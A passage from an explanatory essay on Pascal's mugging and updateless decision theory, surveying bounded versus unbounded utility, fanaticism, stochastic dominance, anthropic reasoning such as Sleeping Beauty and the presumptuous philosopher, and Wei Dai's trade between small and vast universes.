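Yudkowsky found this response less foolish than the Muggle's but "a bit suspicious", since the agent pays someone it is certain is lying. He prefers that the agent admit its prior may have been a mistake. Someone who gave a hypothesis a probability of 10^-100 and then sees evidence favoring it by 10^10 to one shouldn't just update to 10^-90. They should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether 10^-100 was ever a sensible estimate. Yudkowsky accepts that this would be incoherent for an ideal reasoner, but says that agents with limited computing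 power can't foresee everything their assumptions imply. The mugger has to produce the evidence, and can't get $5 by asking the agent to imagine being convinced.

This second response is harder to combine with UDT, because an agent that revises its prior based on what it has seen is doing something close to updating. The agent would also need a rule for which observations justify a revision. Yudkowsky knew of no better prior than one combining the two penalties, but he called the problem "wide-open".

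*Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* argues that the Muggle's reasoning misapplies probability theory. By Bayes' theorem, an observation can overcome a prior of 1/3^^^^3 if the observation was about equally improbable beforehand. Suppose a device picks a random integer between 0 and 3^^^^3 and displays 7. The prior probability of 7 was about 1/3^^^^3, yet the observer has no trouble believing that the device picked it.

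The commenter who had counted the frauds answered that the possibility of random input to the brain puts a lower limit on the probability of any observation. At a million bits per second, a century of experience is about 3 × 10^15 bits. A random source would produce any particular century of experience with a probability of about 2^-(3 × 10^15), which is still immensely greater than 1/3^^^^3. Someone who seems to see the device display 7 should therefore conclude that their senses, memory or reasoning have failed, perhaps by misleading them about what the device does.

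The author conceded that hypotheses about dreams or noise might come to dominate, but argued that they give the agent no particular reason to act one way rather than another, so the tiny chance that the mugger is honest could still decide what the agent does. The commenter replied that partial failures do give reasons to act, because most of what the agent has observed would still be true. Those reasons would all cancel only if there were a "remarkably precise symmetry", and the same difficulty arises with rival muggers.

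The same commenter also raised an objection that applies to any penalty. An agent can't be completely certain that its argument for the penalty is right. Even if it gives only a one-in-a-billion chance that the penalty is wrong and an unpenalized complexity prior is right, a billionth of an enormous expected value is still enormous. The author considered this a fully general counterargument, since it could turn even a nonsense phrase containing "3^^^^3" into a mugging. Yudkowsky's post contains a similar reply, that an agent's general fallibility can't raise the probability of every strange claim, because the probabilities would then add up to more than one. This limits how many hypotheses the agent can take seriously, but a few could still have small probabilities and enormous payoffs.

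### How much whole universes matter

Christiano thinks the leverage penalty addresses the wrong question. The penalty may be a reasonable way to express how unlikely one's own decision is to have a gigantic effect, but an agent can face gigantic stakes even if nobody has unusual leverage.

Suppose there are two equally probable universes, one with 10^20 people and the other with 10^30. Each person faces an everyday choice, and everyone chooses alike. One option gives each person in the smaller universe $1 but costs each person in the larger universe a cent. The total gain is 10^20 dollars and the total loss is 10^28 dollars, so an agent that adds up everyone's gains and losses decides almost entirely on the basis of the larger universe. The leverage penalty does not apply, because nobody's choice affects anyone else except through correlation.

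Soares was also unenthusiastic about adding an artificial penalty. He hoped that a better account of how agents find themselves inside a world would make such gambles improbable without one. In the meantime, he suggested not worrying about 3^^^3 happy people until there is evidence that our actions affect them, like the evidence we already have for perhaps 10^50 future people. Christiano replied that this is inconsistent with anything like a leverage penalty, because it lets the usual sort of evidence establish stakes that large.

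He also pointed out that people have preferences about situations that never arise. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has inconsistent preferences, and learning that B could never happen would not reassure them much. Likewise, an agent that gives a vast universe almost no probability still has to decide how much it would care about what happened there.

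## Can bounded utility or the weights on worlds solve the problem?

Counting frauds and penalizing leverage both leave the agent's values unchanged. A mugger can always name a prize large enough to outweigh its low probability because the agent values each extra happy life as much as the last. If the agent's utility had an upper limit, the mugger could not keep increasing the prize's value to the agent indefinitely. Limiting utility has drawbacks, but unlimited utility causes problems even without a mugger.

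### Why the sums fail to converge

The *St. Petersburg game* is the standard example of a gamble without a finite expected value. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and gets 2 happy days if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. A game of n tosses has a probability of 2^-n and a prize of 2^n days, so each possible length adds one day to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible lengths, so the expected value is infinite.

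De Blanc's proof in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* implies that an agent with a complexity prior and a computable, unbounded utility function faces something at least as bad in every decision. His agent faces an unknown environment that turns inputs into outputs. It has tried finitely many inputs, and it gives some probability to every computable rule that fits the results. It wants to know the expected utility of an input k that it hasn't tried. The proof has three steps:

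1. List all programs in order, and let R(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives on input k. No computable function stays above R. If one did, some program could look up its own place in the list and output the function's value there, so R would be at least that large at that place.
2. For each program that sets a record, construct a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen and whose output on k has a utility at least as large in size as the record. This is possible because utility is computable and unbounded, so a program can search through the outputs until it finds one that is extreme enough.
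3. The weight of such a hypothesis can't fall faster than some computable function allows. The records therefore outgrow 1/weight again and again, and each time, weight × utility is at least 1 in size.

A sum with infinitely many terms of that size does not converge. Updating doesn't help, because the hypotheses agree with all the evidence. Comparing two inputs by the difference in their utilities doesn't help either, because one can construct hypotheses that give one input an enormous utility and the other none.

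De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to whole policies. He assumed that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. If such a utility function is computable and has no upper or lower limit, every policy's expected utility, V(policy), is undefined. The proof works after any finite history, including an empty one, so it applies to a UDT agent that tries to maximize V(policy) before it has seen anything.

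De Blanc lists four possible solutions. The agent could care about more than its perceptions, in which case the proof no longer applies, although the sums might still diverge. Its utility function could be uncomputable. Its prior could exclude some computable environments. Or its utility could be bounded, which guarantees convergence and, he thinks, may be the simplest choice.

### A gamble that is better than itself

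Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* reaches a similar conclusion without a complexity prior or even a utility function. He considers someone who can compare gambles and makes three assumptions:

- *Antisymmetry*: no gamble A is both better and worse than gamble B.
- *Unbounded utilities*: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before.
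- *Dominance*: if one replaces every possible result of a gamble with something better, the gamble as a whole becomes better.

These assumptions contradict one another. Take a gamble with prizes of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on happy days, and replace each prize with a coin toss for the next one:

| Probability | Original prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Nothing | Coin toss for 1 day |
| 1/4 | 1 day | Coin toss for 3 days |
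| 1/8 | 3 days | Coin toss for 9 days |
| 1/16 | 9 days | Coin toss for 27 days |
| ... | ... | ... |

Each replacement is better than the prize it replaces, so by dominance the new gamble is better than the original. The new gamble's chance of giving 1 day is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, its chance of giving 3 days is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on down the table. Its chance of giving nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. These are the same chances as in the original gamble, so the original gamble is better than itself.

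A worse problem arises if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad, because whether the gamble looks good or bad can then depend on how its terms are grouped. Suppose the prizes are +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The first four contributions to the expected value are +0.5, −0.75, +1.125 and about −1.69. Pairing the terms from the start makes every pair negative, so the gamble looks worse than nothing, but setting the first term aside and pairing the rest makes every group positive, so it looks better than nothing. With infinitely many rival beings, the result likewise depended on how Pascal paired them.

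Soares replied that the argument needs gambles built from infinitely many others, and that he wasn't convinced an agent's beliefs have to allow them. Another commenter thought unbounded utilities were fine as long as extremely good and bad events were unlikely enough. An agent can combine any finite number of gambles that meet this condition, and update on evidence, without producing a St. Petersburg game.

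Christiano answered that he had stated this assumption at the start. He also thinks his actual beliefs about the world behave like the St. Petersburg game, at least for quantities such as the expected number of happy people. Another participant pointed out that computable unbounded utilities don't work with a complexity prior. A short program can pick the size of a prize at random and then search for an outcome at least that good, so the prior gives considerable weight to a St. Petersburg game in any such utility.

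The reply is consistent, but it requires a different prior, such as one with a leverage penalty. Restricting each choice to finitely many outcomes would also avoid the contradiction, but this is hardly possible for a UDT agent with a broad prior, because choosing a policy is a single choice whose outcomes include everything that might happen in every world.

### Bounded utility

Suppose an agent's utilities run from 0 to a limit B, and let g be the smallest gain it would bother to secure in an ordinary decision. A hypothesis with weight q can change the comparison between two actions by at most q × B, so it can't outweigh a gain of g by itself if q is less than g/B. (If utilities run from −B to B, the threshold is g/(2B).) Several such hypotheses can still outweigh the gain together if their combined weight is large enough.

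Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a probability of 10^-16 and valued his wallet at one happy day. If his utility can't exceed the value of 10^15 happy days, no offer is worth more than a tenth of a day in expectation, so he keeps the wallet. If the limit is 10^18 days, he still accepts the mugger's original offer. A limit of 3^^^3 days would be useless in practice, so Soares thought the problem concerned enormous finite utilities as much as unbounded ones. With a limit of 10^50 days, a hypothesis needs a weight of at least 10^-50 to outweigh one day, which corresponds to a description of about 166 bits, or about 20 characters of ordinary text.

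Christiano is more relaxed about very large limits. He suggests that an agent that thinks enormous utility might be possible should keep its options open, learn more about its situation and "stay sane". This is sensible advice for an agent that can learn, but a UDT agent doesn't give a world less weight when evidence rules it out.

A ruled-out world decides a UDT agent's choice when qG > pc, where q is that world's prior weight, G is the reward there, c is the loss from the act, and p is the prior weight of what the agent has observed. If utility has a limit B, G can't exceed it, so worlds with q below p × c/B can't decide the choice by themselves. The limit therefore blocks only worlds that are far less probable than the agent's own. Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe worlds like the agent's and 510 bits to describe a ruled-out world that rewards the act. Then q is about a thousandth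 of p, and any reward above about 1,000 times the loss is enough. If the act loses one happy day, a limit of 10^15 happy days easily allows such a reward.

### The price of a limit

Some people reject bounded utility because it doesn't describe what they want. Christiano recalls a passage in which Yudkowsky wrote, "The utility function is not up for grabs," and said that he loves life without an upper bound. If someone values life this way, proving that the preference causes trouble doesn't change it.

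*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows what one has to accept either way. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers a series of exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 10^-21, and almost certainly dies that night.

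Any theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness*: this is nearly the same as fanaticism, since any chance of a large enough finite payoff beats a guaranteed one.
- *Timidity*: at some point, no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny decrease in its probability.
- *Intransitivity*: A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

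An agent that maximizes expected utility is reckless if its utility function is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. Suppose x years of happy life have a utility of x / (x + 1,000), which never reaches 1. The agent accepts the devil's first six exchanges and stops with a 99.4% chance of a million years. A million years has a utility of about 0.999001, while any longer life, discounted for a 0.1% lower chance of success, is worth less than 0.999, so the agent refuses any finite extension of its life that lowers its chance by that much.

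Beckstead and Thomas give a further argument against stopping. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new mechanism saves 10,000 lives in 99% of wins and 999 in the other 1%, which seems much better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by 10 and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change is an improvement, the final raffle is better than the first, but under a timid theory it might not be, because the probability of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

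Bounded utility also makes an agent's choices depend on distant events, because the agent can add very little utility when the total is already close to the limit. Suppose an agent can help bring 100 million happy lives into existence, and x lives have a utility of x / (x + 10^10). If no other lives exist, this raises utility by about 0.01. If a distant galaxy already contains 10^20 happy lives, it raises utility by about 10^-22. An agent that is unsure whether that galaxy is full or empty will choose mostly as if it were empty, even if it gives this a probability of only one in a trillion. Improbable worlds can therefore still dominate the agent's choices, although they are now worlds that contain very little instead of worlds of enormous value.

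Limiting utility also limits how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe, because further years of a terrible life don't seem to become less bad. They also argue that an agent can't avoid recklessness by hedging between theories of value. If it handles its uncertainty about these theories by expected utility, any confidence in a reckless theory makes it reckless.

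### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that one should accept recklessness instead, at least in moral decisions. In his main example, $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for speculative physics research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He argues that funding the research is better, however small the chance. He also defends the version with finitely many lives.

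Most people recoil from this, but Wilkinson doubts their intuitions. In experiments he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a one in a million chance. In another study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People often treat a probability of 1% as zero, which is clearly a mistake, so they may be making the same mistake about much smaller probabilities.

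He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept strange rankings. They must either rank gambles with the same structure differently when the stakes change or let tiny differences in probability matter an absurd amount. Their choices must depend on events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. And they must often refuse to rank gambles the way they know they would rank them if they learned more.

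An agent with a bounded utility function avoids the last of these problems. If it would prefer the risky option whatever it learned, it also prefers that option when it averages over everything it might learn. But its choices depend on ancient Egypt, because happiness there affects how close the world is to the utility bound. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant events and Wilkinson's argument about learning more. Wilkinson has since defended the argument about Egypt against objections from Russell and Goodsell in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

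The arguments for recklessness are strong for gambles with a few outcomes. They are less convincing for an agent with a complexity prior, because its expected utilities don't exist if its computable utility function is unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas also find that recklessness conflicts with plausible dominance principles. Recklessness also means preferring any chance of an infinite payoff to every guaranteed finite one. Robert Aumann took recklessness as a reason to limit utility. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes his argument, without a limit there would always be some prize so good that one should give up a long and happy life for a minute chance of it.

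### Weights as a measure of caring

Instead of limiting utility, one can reconsider the weights that UDT gives to worlds. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers four accounts of what they mean:

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Possible worlds differ in how real they are, and the weights measure this.
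- All possible worlds are real, and the weights express how much the agent cares about each.

Dai mainly objects to all four because the weights seem arbitrary. A prior should represent complete ignorance, but even a complexity prior depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one language over another. He leans toward treating the weights as a measure of how much an agent cares about each world, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. This also fits UDT, in which an agent's observations don't change the weights.

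A commenter objected that one could then adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything goes well. Dai replied that people don't have such values. He asked whether the commenter would start putting all their money into lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. If not, he argued, they already care more about simple worlds. The commenter thought this was a good point but still believed there was a fact about what they would experience, noting that when they had tried wishing for things, they had experienced failure.

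If the weights measure caring, the objection to UDT changes, because a UDT agent that gives up $100 to benefit a ruled-out world isn't ignoring its evidence. The agent can learn from the evidence which world it is in, but not how much to care about the others, so paying is more like giving money to people in another country.

Interpreting the weights as degrees of concern instead of probabilities doesn't change what the agent does. The formula for a policy's value multiplies each world's weight by its utility, so a reward of $100 trillion in a world with a weight of 10^-12 counts for as much under either interpretation. Someone who treats the weights as degrees of concern and still thinks the agent shouldn't pay has to say that they care about that world less than a complexity prior implies.

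One proposal in forum discussions does change the weights, by applying them to individual lives. If it takes K bits to pick out a particular life among all possible universes, the agent gives that life a weight of 2^-K. These weights add up to at most one, so if no single life is worth more than L, the weighted total for all lives is at most L. This limits utility without anyone having to choose a cutoff for the number of lives.

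In ordinary decisions, utility still grows roughly in proportion to the number of people helped, because the people an agent can help each take about the same number of bits to pick out. Saving 1,000 of them counts for about 1,000 times as much as saving one. But suppose a mugger describes a universe that takes 300 bits to specify and contains N people. Picking out a typical person takes about log2 N further bits, so each person has a weight of about 2^-300 / N, and all N together have a weight of about 2^-300. The mugger therefore gains almost nothing by raising the number of people from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3. The leverage penalty also divides by N, but it changes how likely the agent thinks the story is, while the weights represent how much the agent cares.

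This seems a real improvement for an agent that values lives, since its sums converge and it still treats ordinary numbers of people sensibly. But it requires counting a person in a crowded universe for less than an equally happy person in a small one, and someone at an easily described location for more than a neighbor. Many people would reject those values. The limit also fails if a single life can contain 3^^^3 times as much happiness as ours. And although a ruled-out universe can't gain influence by adding people, it can still outweigh the agent's own universe if it is simpler to describe.

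### Ignoring small probabilities

Kaj Sotala proposed on LessWrong that some probabilities are small enough to ignore. Wilkinson discusses a related argument by the philosopher Bradley Monton, who points out that people live only once and briefly. Maximizing expected value tends to work well for someone who can repeat a gamble many times, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at odds of one in 10^16. Wilkinson answers that the argument is less convincing in ethics, where the result depends on decisions by so many people that one of them may eventually win even a very unlikely gamble.

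A fixed threshold also has a technical problem, as Beckstead and Thomas note, because the value of an offer can depend on whether one counts its result as one outcome or many. If someone offers ten years of happy life with a probability of one half, those years could go in a vast number of slightly different ways, each of which might have a probability below the threshold. The offer would then be worth something if "ten years of happy life" is one outcome, but might be worth nothing if each way is counted separately.

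UDT makes this much worse, because it would apply the threshold to prior weights. Suppose the agent ignores worlds with a weight below 10^-10, and then watches 34 tosses of a fair coin. Every sequence has a prior probability of 2^-34, or about 6 × 10^-11, so the agent would have discarded all of them, including the one it sees. An updateful agent can avoid this by applying the threshold after it updates, since the sequence it saw then has a probability of one.

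A UDT agent could instead use a relative threshold and ignore worlds whose weight is below, say, 10^-10 times the weight of what it has observed. It would still pay in the counterfactual mugging, because heads and tails have equal weight. But irrelevant evidence can undo the rule. If a stranger's request had a prior weight of one half, the agent would at first ignore a ruled-out world with a weight of 10^-12. If it then also watched six coin tosses, the weight of what it had observed would fall to about 0.008. The ruled-out world would now be above the threshold, and the agent would have to take its reward into account. To prevent this, the agent would need a rule for which details of its observations to leave out.

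Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, *tail discounting*. The agent ignores the very best and very worst payoffs if the chance of doing at least that well or that badly is below some level, except to break ties. This doesn't discard the agent's own history, since a payoff isn't extreme just because the details that led to it were improbable. For a very small chance of an enormous prize, tail discounting works roughly like a limit on utility, because the prize counts for about as much as the best payoff the agent doesn't ignore. It therefore has the same weakness in UDT, where a ruled-out world can still decide the choice if it is about as probable as the agent's own world. Beckstead and Thomas also think it leads to an especially implausible form of timidity.

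### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes replacing expected utility with a weaker principle. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Agents should reject dominated options but may otherwise choose as they like.

This seems too weak to guide many decisions. A coin toss that gains two happy days or loses one doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing gives a better chance of avoiding a loss. Tarsney's main result is that uncertainty about the rest of the world can change this. Suppose the agent cares about the total number of happy days in the world and has very little idea what that total is. For any given total, winning the toss lets the world reach it if the world would otherwise fall up to two days short, and losing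 makes the world miss it if the world would otherwise exceed it by less than a day. If the agent's uncertainty is spread widely enough, the first case is about twice as likely as the second. The toss then improves the chance of reaching every total, and the agent ought to accept it.

Pascal's choice is different because neither option dominates, so he may keep his wallet. Suppose his uncertainty about the total is spread over about ten billion days. If he pays the mugger, he loses a day, which lowers his chance of reaching a typical total by about 10^-10. The mugger's offer raises that chance by at most 10^-16, however many days the mugger promises. But paying does give Pascal a better chance of reaching some gigantic totals.

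This principle has some advantages for an updateless agent that applies it to its prior. Comparing the chances of reaching each level doesn't require a sum that might fail to converge. If the agent is uncertain enough about everything else, paying in the counterfactual mugging also dominates refusing, because an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100 raises its chance of reaching every level.

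But a UDT agent's own losses can have a tiny prior weight too. After an observation with a prior probability of 10^-30, a terrible injury to the agent barely changes its prior chance of reaching any given level of value. The agent must still avoid the injury if accepting it brings no benefit in any world, because accepting would be dominated. But if accepting it would bring some reward in a world that the observation has ruled out, then perhaps neither choice dominates the other, and the principle would permit the agent to let itself be hurt.

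## Does an updateless agent bet on the largest possible universe?

The world in which the updateless agent paid a stranger for the sake of its trillions of copies was contrived, but worlds with many copies needn't be. Two respectable theories in physics might imply different numbers of observers, and an agent that adds up the gains of all its copies will then strongly favor the theory with more copies.

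### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) describes the best-known case. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. Nothing in the physics favors either. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is about a trillion times more likely to be true.

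The philosopher relies on the *self-indication assumption*, under which people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who might exist. A theory then gains probability in proportion to the number of observers it predicts, because more observers means more chances to be one of them. Under the main rival assumption, the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from only the observers who exist if a given theory is true. Each theory keeps its ordinary probability, so the two theories stay equally likely.

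Bostrom thinks the philosopher is wrong and offers another case. In it, a wheel of fortune has a one in a thousand chance of creating a million people, and otherwise creates one. By the self-indication assumption, anyone who finds that they exist should favor the million by about 1,000 to 1, even though everything they see fits equally well with being alone. And if, on one theory, the universe holds infinitely many observers, the assumption makes that theory certain before anyone has made any astronomical observations. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* adds that a satisfactory theory of an infinite universe arguably exists already, so by this reasoning the philosopher should have rejected both of the physicists' finite theories.

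In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) takes the philosopher's side. He imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten people on heads or a thousand on tails. If God had created both groups, everybody would agree that a given person was probably in the larger one. Olum sees no reason to treat possible people differently, so he gives tails a probability of 99%. Suppose instead that God creates ten billion people on tails and N on heads. If N is zero, anyone who exists knows the coin landed tails. If N is one, the rival view puts the probability of heads at one half, a jump that Olum finds odd. On his view, the probability rises gradually with N.

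Someone could abuse this reasoning by inventing a theory on which every planet has 10^(10^100) copies. Olum answers that the tiny prior probability of such a theory cancels its advantage in numbers. But a complexity prior wouldn't give the theory a low enough probability to do that, because 10^(10^100) takes very few bits to describe.

### What linked copies should do

A UDT agent doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it assigns prior probabilities to worlds and not to which person it is within them. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) builds a theory on the same idea. It works out what a group of copies should do using only the probabilities that an observer outside all the worlds would assign to each world.

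His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once. On tails they wake her twice, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the wakings apart, so on tails she either buys twice or not at all. If the price is x and she cares about her total winnings, buying is worth

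1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2,

and she should pay anything up to two thirds of a pound. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, buying is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, and she should pay at most 50p. Philosophers have long argued about whether a Beauty who has just woken should give heads a probability of one half or one third. Armstrong's two Beauties behave as if they took opposite sides, but they agree about the coin and differ only in what they want.

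*Against Self-Location* (2024) has a similar example in which five copies of a person are randomly given the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and each bets on which number she has. To maximize total winnings, they should all bet on 1, since two of them will be right. Each copy also gets food in proportion to her number. If winnings are instead weighted by body mass, and the copy with the 10 ends up more than twice as heavy as a copy with a 1, they should all bet on 10, even though no fact about which copy one is has changed.

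Armstrong extends anthropic decision theory to agents who aren't identical, using what he calls *self-confirming linkings*. A linking is a restriction on what two agents can jointly decide, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. For twins, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" isn't, because twins who both believed it would still do the same thing. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would accept it too, and then maximizes expected utility.

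An agent who counts the copies twice can accept bets that lose money on average. Suppose Beauty gives tails a probability of two thirds, as the self-indication assumption recommends, and also reasons that she buys two coupons on tails. She will then pay up to 80p for a coupon. At 75p, she loses an average of 12.5p per experiment, so beforehand she would have wanted her later self to refuse. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that such objections apply only under certain conditions, most notably that the agent is altruistic toward others in the same position. It also argues that an agent's beliefs shouldn't depend on whether she is altruistic.

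A causal decision theorist who ignores her copies' choices avoids the double counting, and her beliefs about which copy she is can sometimes make up for ignoring those choices. But *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that in some problems, no theory of such beliefs within a broad class leads her to follow the policy that was best in advance.

### A ticket on the larger universe

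Now apply this to the physicists' theories. Suppose they have equal prior weight, and that the smaller universe contains one copy of the agent and the larger contains 10^12. Each copy can pay x dollars for a ticket that returns $1 if the larger theory is true. For copies that maximize their total winnings, buying is worth

1/2 × 10^12 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x,

which is positive until x is within about a trillionth of a dollar of $1. For copies that maximize their average winnings, it is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so they pay at most 50 cents.

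A selfish copy's bet depends on what it identifies with. Armstrong describes one kind of copy that identifies with whichever copy exists in the smaller universe, since they are psychologically the same, and this kind bets like an average-maximizer. Another kind identifies only with its own body, which might never have existed in the smaller universe, and it bets like a total-maximizer. Armstrong suspects that people find the philosopher absurd because they picture him as selfish in the first way, and such a philosopher should bet at even odds.

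The 50-cent limit depends on whom the agent includes in the average. Suppose each universe also contains 1,000 people who never see a ticket, and the agent includes them. In the larger universe they hardly affect the average gain, which is still about 1 − x. In the smaller one they reduce the average loss to x/1,001, because only one person in 1,001 buys a ticket. The agent will now pay up to 99.9 cents. Armstrong finds the same effect with Sleeping Beauty, whose limit rises from 50p toward two thirds of a pound as the outside population grows. The limit stays at 50 cents if the copies make up the same share of the population in both universes.

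### If the larger theory is improbable

Suppose the physicists give the theory with the larger universe a prior probability of only 10^-9. An agent that maximizes the total still gives the larger universe 10^-9 × 10^12 = 1,000 times as much weight as the smaller one.

| What the copies maximize | Highest price with equal priors | Highest price if the larger theory has a prior of 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
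| Total winnings | Almost exactly $1 | About 99.9 cents |
| Average winnings | 50 cents | A billionth of a dollar |

The total-maximizer pays 99.9 cents for a ticket it believes is almost certainly worthless. Armstrong says a bet like this is no more counterintuitive than maximizing expected utility when the utilities are large and the probabilities very small. This is a modest defense, since Pascal's mugging is itself an example of such maximization.

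The agent still assesses the evidence correctly. It gives the larger theory the same probability as the physicists do, and it would tell them to run their experiment. It makes this bet because it cares a trillion times as much about a result that a trillion copies share, and someone who finds the bet absurd should probably question that way of valuing results.

Evidence also changes how much the agent will pay. Suppose the experiment is wrong once in a million times, and it favors the smaller universe. If the theories started out equally likely, the expected number of copies who see this result is about a million in the larger universe and one in the smaller, so the total-maximizer still pays up to 99.9999 cents. But if the larger theory started at 10^-9, the result turns its 1,000-to-1 advantage into a 1,000-to-1 disadvantage, and the agent pays only about a tenth of a cent. If the experiment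 is never wrong, no copy in the larger universe sees this result, so a ticket bought after seeing it never pays and even a UDT agent won't buy one.

The case becomes Pascalian when the number of copies can grow much faster than the prior falls. With a complexity prior, a theory with 3^^^3 copies takes only a few more bits to specify than one with 10^12, and no realistic experiment is reliable enough to outweigh the difference in copies. An agent that maximizes total utility, with no upper bound, would bet on the larger universe, then on an even larger one. There is no largest possible universe for it to settle on, and its expected utilities may not converge.

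### A trade between small and large universes

Wei Dai's argument can also support the opposite conclusion. In an October 2014 LessWrong post, he asked whether the potential astronomical waste in our universe is too small to care about. *Astronomical waste* is the value lost if the universe's resources go unused instead of supporting worthwhile lives. Dai's post gives an estimate of around 10^120 operations for the total computation possible in our universe, which people once thought might be unlimited.

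He imagines two people from the time when the question was open. Tom wants the greatest total welfare, and Eve cares mostly about herself in the near future. Both think the universe can support either 3^^^3 operations or only 10^120, with equal probability. They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns ($1 million), and if it turns out to be vast, Eve will give Tom $100,000.

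Eve gains $450,000 on average. Let R be the number of times more that a dollar is worth to Tom in the vast universe, where it could help to secure a far greater future. The deal is good for him if

1/2 × $100,000 × R > 1/2 × $1,000,000,

that is, if R is above 10, and with these universes R could be enormous.

Dai was mainly interested in a single person with mixed values. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that someone unsure about morality should imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Delegates who care about total welfare would have traded their votes in small universes for extra votes in vast ones. We now seem to live in a small universe, so they would have no votes left here, and the person should stop worrying about astronomical waste. Dai still cared about it, and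 asked whether he should act as if the delegates had made the deal.

An updateful Tom would refuse to pay once he knew the universe was small. For an updateless Tom, this is a counterfactual mugging with Eve in Omega's role. Unlike the ticket, the deal binds him *because* the evidence has ruled out the vast universe.

The deal is still good for Tom if the vast universe has a prior probability of 10^-12 rather than 1/2, as long as R is above about 10^13. Eve gladly agrees, and Tom almost certainly hands over his fortune in return for $100,000 in a universe that almost certainly doesn't exist.

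### Should the agent honor the trade?

One reply to Dai was that if the delegates can make deals, they may as well agree permanently on a single goal, provided that it takes account of later discoveries. But such a goal can still neglect total welfare in a small universe. Eve's delegates want Tom's delegates to have less power whatever happens, and Tom's delegates will give up the small universe for more power in the vast one, so both sides would vote for a goal that neglects total welfare in the small universe.

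Others blamed the parliament. Dai admitted that his example made him more skeptical of it, but he thought banning trades also had a drawback. Without trades, a person may choose option B even though every moral theory they take seriously ranks option A at least as high.

Another reply was that ordinary reasoning already explains much of the effect. A philanthropist who splits a fortune between near-term and long-term causes should give more to the long term on learning that the universe is vast, and less on learning that it is small, because the opportunities have changed. This is true, but it supports only a shift in spending, not abandoning the small universe altogether. A universe with 10^120 operations can still hold far more welfare than anyone alive today could use, so Tom has no ordinary reason to give up on it. The same commenter doubted that people in a vast universe could keep their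 side of the bargain, because huge sacrifices of comfort tend to make people less productive for years. If they couldn't, the other side would have no reason to keep the bargain either.

When somebody asked Dai for an argument against following UDT here, he said he knew of no specific one. But he said that the conclusion was counterintuitive, that UDT might be wrong, and that nobody really knew what its mathematics implies for humans.

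Much depends on whether the agent's values form a single utility function or are represented by separate parties that bargain. An agent with a single function that adds Tom's concerns to Eve's has nobody to trade with. In each universe it spends its money where it does the most good by that function, and its spending in one universe doesn't affect the other. So even under UDT, the agent can ignore the vast universe once it has ruled it out. The trade arises only between separate parties, and their bargain depends on how much they knew when they made it. Dai's delegates never actually met, so whether he owes anything depends on which of his past states of ignorance he imagines them meeting in.

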